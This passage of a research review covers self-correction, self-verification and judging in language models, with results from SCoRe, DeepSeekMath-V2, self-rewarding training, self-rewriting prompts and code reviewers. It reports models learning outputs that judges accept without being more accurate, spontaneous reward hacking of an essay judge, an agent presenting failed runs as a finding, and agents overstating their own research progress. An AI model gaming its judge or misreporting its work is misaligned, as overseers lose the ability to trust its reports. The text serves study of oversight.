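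Repeated training then reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds in four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at about the same speed whatever the size. This would be expected if each round removes the errors that the model can detect and leaves the rest. The models' answers also became less varied. After more rounds, the models were more likely to produce a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not verify rare right answers and so learned to stop giving them. Some of the first round's improvement was unrelated to judgement, because two of the models had learned the required answer format.

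New information can keep the gap from closing. A stronger checker provides some, and prompting the same checker in different ways also helps a little. For Qwen-2 72B, the best of three checking methods alone gave a gap of 2.5 points, while requiring an answer to pass all three gave 3.7.

### Teaching a model to correct itself

Improving a model's first answers does not make it better at revising them. An obvious way to teach revision is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of this method with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, then built an alternative called SCoRe. The rates in the table are calculated from the published shares of problems whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

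| Training | First answer | After one revision round | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitate the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
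| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained only on examples of its successful corrections changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right made the models revise less often, and one model's revisions no longer made any difference. Training by imitation mostly affected how often the models changed an answer and did little to improve their choice of which answers to change.

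The examples also went out of date as training on paired answers continued. The model became better at correcting a stored set of first answers but worse at correcting its own, because its mistakes had changed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Examples from other sources can show a model behaviour that it would rarely produce, but training on its own attempts corrects the model in the situations it reaches.

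Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, yet the ordinary version also failed to teach revision. On the training problems, a model can earn as much by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone as by learning to correct it, and the models settled on the first option. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards a right second answer while holding the first answer close to what the untrained model would give, so the only way to earn more is to revise well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

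α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With α set to 2 for illustration, correcting a wrong answer scores a total of 3, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. A model could therefore raise its score by deliberately getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. There is no sign that this happened, since first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

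Both stages of SCoRe contributed to the gain from revising, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. On a programming test, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Revision also helped more than independent sampling at equal compute. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions added 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions and their 16 revisions added 10.5.

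If the two rates stayed constant over further rounds, accuracy would approach 24% for the untrained model and 86% for the trained one. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, and they caution that later rounds may work less well. SCoRe doesn't contradict the finding that unaided self-correction is weak, because it needed an answer key during training. Once trained, the model no longer needs that external feedback when it answers.

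Later methods build on the same principle. ThinkTwice, by Chen and colleagues, alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to refine solutions, with the same right-or-wrong reward for both. Another approach trains the verifier first, because a poor verifier limits both revision and training. In self-distillation, which spread quickly in 2026, a copy of the model receives extra information, such as a reference solution. The model then makes its own attempts and is trained to match the word choices the copy would make in them. The basic method consistently fails on models that reason at length. One reason is that the better-informed copy writes shorter, more direct text, and the model learns that style instead of the substance.

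### A trained judge of judges

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case where a second critique level helped. The researchers wanted a model to write mathematical proofs, and comparing a final number with an answer key is not enough to grade a proof. They had experts mark model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict the mark. The verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its mark and the expert's.

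Under this scheme, a verifier could give a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason and still earn full reward. So the experts also marked the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right mark with a false explanation no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. The meta-verifier measured this quality, and its scores were also part of the reward, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

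The proof writer had a similar weakness. When assessing its own proofs, it tended to declare them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model listed the flaws accurately, but it earned nothing if the model called it perfect.

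As the proofs improved, the experts needed more time to mark them. Shao and colleagues reasoned that confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one, which is the assumption behind recursive oversight. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check every reported flaw. A proof got a low mark if enough analyses reported flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if none did. They sent unclear cases to the experts or removed them from the data set. In the last two training rounds this process replaced the experts completely, and in spot checks its marks agreed well with the experts' marks.

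The trained model benefited from repeated revision. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average score of its final proofs rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased from one to eight. The model stopped early if it gave itself full marks. It could also pick out its better proofs, since the ones it marked highest scored well above average. Shao and colleagues scored these proofs with their own verifier, but human experts checked the results of a larger search, in which the model wrote and refined dozens of proofs per problem. With that search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

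The paper doesn't report on a proof writer trained without the meta-verifier, so how much the meta-verifier contributed to that success is unknown. But it differed from the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which had no source of truth beyond the model's own preferences and drifted towards giving high marks. The meta-verifier learned from expert marks, and it judged whether a particular step in a proof was wrong, which has a definite answer.

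### Scores that rise while quality does not

A model trained on its own verdicts can learn to produce answers that its judge accepts more often without becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about grade-school maths answers and measured accuracy with a hidden answer key. The models had to answer without showing any working, which held the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy to about 21%. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of that version's answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

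Other judges also accepted the new mistakes more often. A Gemma model's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama model's from 48% to 57%. Even a panel of three model families that all had to agree accepted 55%, up from 44%. Using that panel as the reward didn't solve the problem. The wrong answers were tidy and plausible but contained incorrect arithmetic. They had not become longer or gained flattering phrases, so they differ from the hacked solutions of Kenton and colleagues, which imitated the judge's comments.

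A judge's acceptance rate can exceed a model's true accuracy by at most the share of answers the model gets wrong. That limit is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. When the same 4-billion-parameter model could show its working, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was under nine points. Strong models are therefore fairly safe from this failure on easy tasks. The risk is greater on tasks they often get wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want automated feedback.

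Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it saw the answer and was told to recompute it. Training with the judge that committed first kept the acceptance of wrong answers at zero. This worked so well because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model it was judging got wrong. Committing first gives much less protection against wrong answers when the judge can't solve the problem.

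Rewards can also become unstable during training. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained an image model to show clothes on a person. A judge with a checklist failed 11% of items at the start, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% by the end, although the images were of similar quality at different points. Even a reward based on a genuine check of correctness does not guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues describe code models whose success rate rose under such a reward and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

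When the writer and judge share errors, training may also amplify a bias the model already has. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour its most confident mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyses the simplest self-reward, the probability the model already assigns to an answer. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are right. A model's preference for its own output could add to this problem, particularly in weak models. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), all 11 models favoured their own output, and the weakest did so most strongly.

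Repeated training does not always amplify a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) started with models that had a particular trait and trained successive models on the outputs of earlier ones. With ordinary imitation, the trait mostly did not grow. Where it did, changing the random seed usually removed the effect, and the affected models tended to collapse into repeated fragments or strings of emoji, which a developer would notice. The exception was continual DPO, in which each round trains the previous round's model further on preferred and rejected answers. With this method, a model could become markedly more biased and still appear to work normally, apart from writing shorter sentences. Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models also learn through repeated rounds of DPO.

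## Observations of open-ended loops and deployed agents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers scored each round against an answer key, a set of tests or a checklist. Much real work has no such standard. Someone who asks a model to "improve" a report, or to keep working on a program until it is good, leaves the model to decide what counts as better and when to stop. The evidence on these open-ended loops is thinner, and much of it comes from observing models without matched runs for comparison.

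### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and the tools to rewrite it. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. The usual limit was 20 adopted versions.

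Each model worked under three instructions. The first said it had no assigned goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools, the second told it to make itself happier, and the third told it to make itself better, whatever it took "better" to mean. Three runs for each combination of model and instruction made 54 runs, with 3,727 test conversations. The table shows how many runs each model chose to end.

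| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
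| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Both Claude models ended every run, usually within three versions. GPT-4o ended one run in nine. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's other runs continue past the limit, and the model was still rewriting its prompt at version 101.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. That is clearly true of the Claude models, but the other four respond strongly to the instruction. Together they ended 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier and 1 of 12 when told to become better. The rate varied less between the four models, from 6 of 9 runs for Grok-4 to 1 of 9 for GPT-4o. An open request to improve something seems to keep these models going. But each combination of model and instruction had only three runs, so one different outcome would change its rate by a third. Some of the unfinished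 runs might also have ended later. One Grok-4 run did not stop until version 20, and a technical limit cut off that model's three "better" runs at version 18 or 19.

The runs that didn't stop continued in different ways. GPT-4o kept the same outline and swapped words within it. Between versions 49 and 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", and the model called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 kept lengthening a list of virtues, and one revision added only "health literacy". Gemini 3 Pro, when told to become happier, gave itself a new persona in each version and criticised the previous one. In one run, its persona was the Weaver three times and the Gardener four times. GPT-5.1 responded to the same instruction by giving itself permission to do things, such as be glad that it exists, until one prompt reached about 2,800 words.

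The models that always stopped also tested more and rejected more of their own drafts. This pattern has exceptions, so it does not establish that careful testing leads a model to stop. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts but ended only two runs. When told to become better, Grok-4 never stopped, even though it reused earlier test questions 37 times, far more often than any other model, to check that it had not lost earlier gains.

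### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov then audited a sample of the changes from the "better" runs, using questions that the models had written to test their own drafts. For each question, the model generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. Stroganov presented each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

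The first prompt a model writes replaces an empty one, so the first comparison is between the model's behaviour under its own instructions and its default behaviour. Later comparisons are between successive versions of the prompt. Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which the new prompt's answer was better, was worse, or received no stable verdict.

| Model | First prompt against none | Later versions against the previous one |
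|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| Total | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

In the 60 later comparisons, the judge preferred the new answer nine times and the old one eleven times, although the models had adopted each of these changes as an improvement.

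GPT-4o's results are hard to interpret because it reversed its verdict in all 20 comparisons when the order changed, which means it was choosing by position. The swapped adjectives suggest that its rewrites may well have changed nothing of substance, but a judge this biased could not have detected a modest improvement.

GPT-5.1's new prompts lost eight comparisons and won three, counting first and later prompts together. The judge tended to find the answers under the newer prompts wordier and less concrete. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. Each model also judged its own answers, so the audit has no outside standard. It can show that a model adopted changes it did not later judge to be improvements, but not that the answers stayed equally good.

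The audit provides the least evidence about the models that stopped. The two Claude models adopted only three later changes in these runs, too few to show whether they stopped at the right point or too early. Any loop that a model can end itself has this problem. The long runs come from the models and instructions for which stopping is hard, so comparing them with short runs doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rounds.

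All six models typically judged a draft on a single conversation per test question, although their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained a change, a test result or a decision to stop, and found no case where a model considered that an apparent difference might be due to chance.

### Stated values in the rewritten prompts

Stroganov checked the text of prompts that models had rewritten for themselves for drift away from the values their developers trained into them. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and they were already in the first version of the prompt. A search of the 134 prompts that models wrote with no assigned goal found no words such as "overthrow", "enslave" and "power-seeking". "Harm" appeared only in passages about refusing or avoiding it, or about helping someone in a crisis.

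The stability was only partial. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. These losses may not matter much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight ("Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.") and noticed no loss of ability when it tested the last cut, from 50 words to eight.

These results cover only the text of the prompts, and Stroganov did not test whether the models behaved differently. GPT-4o kept its vocabulary of values through 100 rewrites that had no detectable effect on its answers, so the words can persist without affecting behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's results on self-prediction are another reason not to treat a stable list of values as stable behaviour. The loop may also have revealed little new. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values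 without the loop, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models', though by small margins.

### Essays that please the judge

When a loop gives a model a score to raise, reward hacking becomes possible, even without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) showed this with older models. One model edited essays that people had written, and another judged each draft against a rubric that both could see. The judge returned a numerical score with comments and suggestions, which the first model used to write the next draft. Over successive rounds the judge's scores rose, but separate scores from human annotators did not.

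Unlike in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Zhou, the model's weights never changed. The judge's feedback within the loop was enough to produce this result. Because the human score stayed flat, the essays did not necessarily get worse, but a system that kept revising for as long as the judge's score rose would have kept using computation on changes that readers did not value. Such a loop is also easy to prolong because essay quality is subjective and there is always something else to suggest.

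### Code that gets less secure

Software has a firmer standard, because tests can show whether a program works. But a working program can still have security vulnerabilities, which ordinary tests rarely check for.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had models revise code over ten rounds, using several prompting strategies, and tracked the vulnerabilities. Some revisions made the code safer, but later rounds often cancelled these gains by adding subtler flaws, so security worsened over the full sequence. Flaws also appeared at a higher rate in later rounds than in early ones. Explicitly asking for better security did not prevent this, because the models often introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing obvious ones. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites earlier work in which vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

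The revised programs became more complex and less secure, and the more complex ones tended to have more vulnerabilities. Revision itself could be the cause, or each round could be adding code, and larger programs have more places for a flaw. If size is the problem, a developer could keep revising but ask for small changes and reject any that add code the task does not need.

More recent models have the same weakness. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) tested three, including GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them made both Java and Python code worse over repeated refinement. Vulnerabilities grew fastest when the models were asked to add features.

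How much worse the code became depends heavily on how it was reviewed. Static analysis, in which a tool scans code for known bad patterns without running it, gave degradation rates of 4.2% to 10.5%. When a language model reviewed what the code did, the rate was 42.5% for GPT-5-Nano and 46.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The reviewing model probably raised some false alarms, as model critics in other experiments did, so the higher figures may be too high. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the safeguard of scanning the code after every round and rejecting any change that adds a reported vulnerability, because this can only stop flaws that the scanner recognises.

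*Does Fixing Break Security?* applies the same concern to the code that configures servers and networks. It measures security after every repair round instead of only at the end, so it can detect a repair that fixes the reported error but introduces a new vulnerability. The paper notes that giving a model verified examples to copy from makes the first version of its code more secure, but that earlier studies of this method did not check whether the benefit lasts through repeated repairs.

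### Model reviewers in daily use

Developers now also use models to review code in ordinary work, where wrong comments do much harm only if they are frequent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

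The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, so it does more than reread its own side's work. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. In the terms used for revision, the results of these searches and runs are external feedback.

They also trained the reviewer to say less. A comment is worth making only if its expected benefit is positive:

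P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another ten minutes. A comment that is right half the time then saves 20 minutes on average, while one that is right a fifth of the time loses a minute. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs, because engineers stop using a reviewer they find noisy. For a judge used in training, they recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more errors, since missed errors matter more there.

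When the reviewer comments, authors change their code in 52.7% of cases. The figure is 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so a much lower figure there could have meant that the model was overlooking its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two figures similar and infer that using the same model for both roles has not meaningfully weakened oversight.

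That inference is less certain than it looks. The seven-point gap might reflect a poorer reviewer, easier tasks for Codex, or authors who take less interest in code they did not write. A change made in response to a comment also doesn't prove that the comment was right, particularly since authors often have Codex make the change. And the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they leave out problems it missed because it shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the code.

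In another test, which bears directly on depth, they varied how much the reviewer could reason and counted how many known serious problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of them, and extra reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it. On code written by Codex, however, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems at every token limit, and its performance fell faster as the limit shrank. All the known problems had been flagged by an earlier reviewer model and confirmed by people, so the test leaves out any flaw that both generations of reviewer would miss. Goel and colleagues' evidence that capable models make similar mistakes suggests there could be a fair number of such flaws.

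OpenAI also reports that fewer changes need bug fixes after they go in. Every internal change goes through the reviewer, so there is no control group, and the coding models improved over the same period. Comparing changes that received more review with changes that received less would not isolate the reviewer's effect either, because harder changes may get more review. For example, easy changes might get one round, which leaves bugs in 2% of them, while hard changes get four rounds, which cut the share with bugs from 16% to 8%. The changes reviewed four times would then be four times as likely to have bugs as those reviewed once, even though the extra review had halved their bug rate.

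Another problem is that companies choose what to publish. Trębacz and colleagues mention problems that the reviewer caught before a launch, but don't report how many serious bugs it approved. They do warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, much as Elasky and colleagues' model judge came to rely on its critic.

A reviewer that supplies evidence may reduce that risk. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an agent that builds the changed software and uses it as a person would, by starting servers, opening a browser and entering commands. It then posts a verdict with the commands, their output and screenshots, so that a developer can check its basis. If several quite different approaches fail, the agent is supposed to report what it could not verify. OpenHands makes the product, and its account describes the intended behaviour more than it measures performance.

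### Agents judging their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work and published the failures. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the background a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

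One of the failures shows how a loop can go wrong when the agent interprets its own results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent needed to question its own set-up, since more rounds of analysis on the same data could have produced a more polished report of the same mistake.

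The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported similar results. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

Poor judgement could also lead a loop to keep the wrong draft. In the October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. A model that can't identify the flaws in the cluttered version might rate it above the simple one, and so keep the worse draft, even if it has no bias towards its own work.

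Agents can also make little progress despite having plenty of room to iterate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an evaluation in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as a form of self-distillation that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. These early results are based on a single technique, so they are a weak guide to other research problems. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning against taking an agent's account of its own progress at face value.

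## Sorting models into those that gain, stay flat or lose

Researchers have proposed several rules for sorting models by whether they get better, stay the same or get worse when they check their own work. This information would be useful to someone choosing a model for an agent or a code reviewer. However, the rules use different evidence and different thresholds, so the same model can be classed as getting worse under one rule and as unaffected under another.

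### Labels for reasoning length

Gema and colleagues labelled how each model's performance on each task changed as its reasoning grew longer. A trend is positive (accuracy rises) or inverse (accuracy falls) if the change is more than 2% and the confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true accuracies, do not overlap. A change of more than 2% with overlapping intervals is noisy, and a smaller change is flat. A fifth label, saturated, has no stated threshold. For the task of predicting a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is a change of 0.05 in the typical size of the model's error.

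They applied the rule to nine models on five tasks, under both forced and natural reasoning lengths, which gave 90 labels. The table shows 12 of them. "Flat" here includes results marked as saturated.

| Task | Reasoning length | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fruit, with mathematical distractions | Forced | Flat | Flat |
| | Natural | Flat | Inverse |
| Counting fruit, with code distractions | Forced | Positive | Flat |
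| | Natural | Flat | Noisy |
| Logic puzzles | Forced | Noisy | Noisy |
| | Natural | Inverse | Inverse |

Longer reasoning helps o3, hurts it or makes no difference, depending on the task and on whether the model sets its own reasoning length. On the task with mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's performance stays flat when the length is set for it, but when it sets its own length, it performs worse as its reasoning gets longer. Neither model fits a single category across all three tasks.

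The labels also cover different ranges of reasoning for different models. Gema and colleagues could switch reasoning off in Claude and DeepSeek-R1 but not in OpenAI's o-series models, whose trends therefore start at the "low" setting. Claude Opus 4 answered the fruit questions almost perfectly without reasoning, and its inverse label takes into account the fall from that score. Any similar fall in o3 between no reasoning and "low" would not have been measured. o3 also tended to write less on the questions with mathematical distractions, which Gema and colleagues think may partly explain its stability.

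A single label also can't describe a model whose accuracy rises and then falls as its answers get longer. With code distractions and natural answer lengths, o3's accuracy followed this pattern, especially when there were more than two distractions. Comparing only the shortest and longest answers could miss both the rise and the fall.

The thresholds require strong evidence to classify a change as a gain or loss, but little to classify it as flat. Suppose a model scores about 90% on 500 questions at each of two reasoning lengths. Each 95% interval extends about 2.6 points either way, so the scores must differ by about 5.3 points before the intervals stop overlapping. A direct test of the difference would detect a gap of 3.7 points. A one-point fall on 100 questions counts as flat, although the true change could easily be a fall of eight points. This matters more for small tests that use the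 same rule than for Gema and colleagues, who used 2,500 questions for each fruit task and ran each reasoning budget three times.

A "gain", "flat" or "lose" label assigned for one resource, such as model size, doesn't carry over to another, such as reasoning length. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. When Gema and colleagues gave reasoning models these tasks, accuracy declined very little with longer reasoning.

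### A boundary for revision rounds

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested the effect of revision rounds on models answering grade-school maths, competition maths and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (That makes eight models, although the paper gives the total as seven.) Liu and Meng propose a corruption rate of 0.5% as the boundary, and report that it cleanly separates the three models that did not lose accuracy from those that did.

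Part of this is arithmetic, since a corruption rate close enough to zero is always safe. What happens above 0.5% depends on the break-even condition, which Liu and Meng also use. For a model with starting accuracy p and correction rate c, the highest corruption rate that avoids a loss is

c(1 − p)/p

If a model corrects 10% of its errors, it breaks even when it spoils about 0.5% of its correct answers at a starting accuracy of 95%, 2.5% at 80% and 10% at 50%. We would therefore expect a boundary near 0.5% for strong models on tests where they already score highly. Harder questions would move the boundary, even for the same models.

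Zhang's published counts for open-weight models show how much it can vary. The fourth column, calculated from those counts, gives the highest corruption rate each model could have had without losing accuracy.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Corruption rate | Highest rate without a loss | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes-or-no reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 3.4% | +1.7 |
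| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school maths | 79.5% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal reasoning | 66.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal reasoning | 64.2% | 3.4% | 14.8% | +7.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, grade-school maths | 92.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 |

All four gains came with corruption rates well above 0.5%. The two rows for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are the most telling. It corrected almost the same share of its errors on both tasks, 26.5% in causal reasoning and 27.3% in maths, and it spoiled a smaller share of its right answers in maths. It still gained in causal reasoning and lost slightly in maths, because it started at 64% on one and 92% on the other. (It often ran out of tokens on the maths problems, so its rates there are less certain.)

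The 0.5% boundary may hold for Liu and Meng's models on their three tests, but it looks more like a consequence of high starting accuracy than a property of the models. GPT-5 lost accuracy in their results but gained slightly on Lee and colleagues' harder problems, where most of its first answers failed.

Liu and Meng's best evidence that corruption matters comes from changing a prompt. When they told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it, its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2, a difference far too large to be chance. A corruption rate of 2% can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Because the gain was so small, the model must have corrected almost nothing under the new prompt, which probably worked mainly by stopping it from changing its answers. Liu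 and Meng likewise think that a better prompt can prevent losses, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

If one instruction can move GPT-4o-mini from the group that loses to the group that stays flat, the label describes the model and the instruction together. Reitich concludes that correction and corruption rates are "not fixed properties of a model" and found that both rates changed when a judge model saw the same four candidate answers in a different order.

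### Fitted curves

Yang and colleagues' formula can also sort models by whether they start below or above their predicted limit. This improves on a fixed corruption boundary because it accounts for the correction rate and the starting accuracy, but relying on a single round of data is risky.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* illustrates the risk. After one round, DeepSeek had corrected 17% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 and Claude about 27% to 28% of theirs. If those rates stayed constant and no corrected answer went wrong again, three rounds would correct 42% of DeepSeek's errors and a little over 60% of the other two models'. GPT-3.5 and Claude reached 68% and 61%, roughly as forecast, but DeepSeek levelled off at about 20%, less than half of its forecast.

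To support its view that DeepSeek's errors were deeper, the paper reports that only 22% were calculation mistakes, which a second look can often catch, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5. But with only 30 errors, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's first-round correction rate runs from roughly 6% to 35%. A true rate of 6% per round would correct 17% of the errors after three rounds, close to the observed result. One round was too few to distinguish DeepSeek from the weaker models, but the difference was clear by the third.

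### One result with three labels

An invented example shows how much the choice of sorting rule matters. A model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly. It then revises its answers, fixing 12 wrong ones but making 20 right ones wrong, so its accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.4%.

The model counts as flat under Gema and colleagues' threshold because its accuracy changed by less than two points. It clearly loses under Liu and Meng's boundary because it changed 20 of its 450 right answers (4.4%) to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a correction rate of 24% and an accuracy limit of 84.4%, which implies that the model would keep losing accuracy for many rounds.

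The data support none of these labels firmly. With b corrections and d corruptions among n questions, the change in accuracy is (b − d)/n and its standard error is

√(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

The change here is −1.6 points with a standard error of 1.13, which gives a 95% interval from about −3.8 to +0.6. The true effect could therefore be a loss, no change or a small gain. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur more than one time in five. The predicted limit is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 91% that includes the starting accuracy of 90%.

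In a larger test with the same proportions of corrections and corruptions, the interval would just exclude zero at about 960 questions, but a four-in-five chance of detecting the loss would require about 2,000. To show instead that the model is flat, a researcher would need the whole interval to lie within a margin they consider negligible. If that margin is two points either way, the test needs more than 600 questions even if corrections and corruptions are exactly equal.

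Recording each answer before and after revision also narrows the interval. A researcher who knew only the two totals, 450 and 442, would have to treat them as separate samples, and the interval would widen to between −5.4 and +2.2.

Many published effects are large enough to pass this test. Zhang's interval for Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain on grade-school maths is 22.9 to 28.4 points, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's 6.5-point gain is 4.6 to 8.4. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the counts, and results from another run of the same model could vary by more.

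Zhang's work also comes close to testing whether labels hold on new questions. For each model and task, a selector chose whether to keep all the first answers, revise them all or use a trained gate. In 10 of 82 cases, the chosen option scored below the first answers. These exploratory results suggest that even a label for one model on one task can fail on new questions.

### Answers that the marking program cannot read

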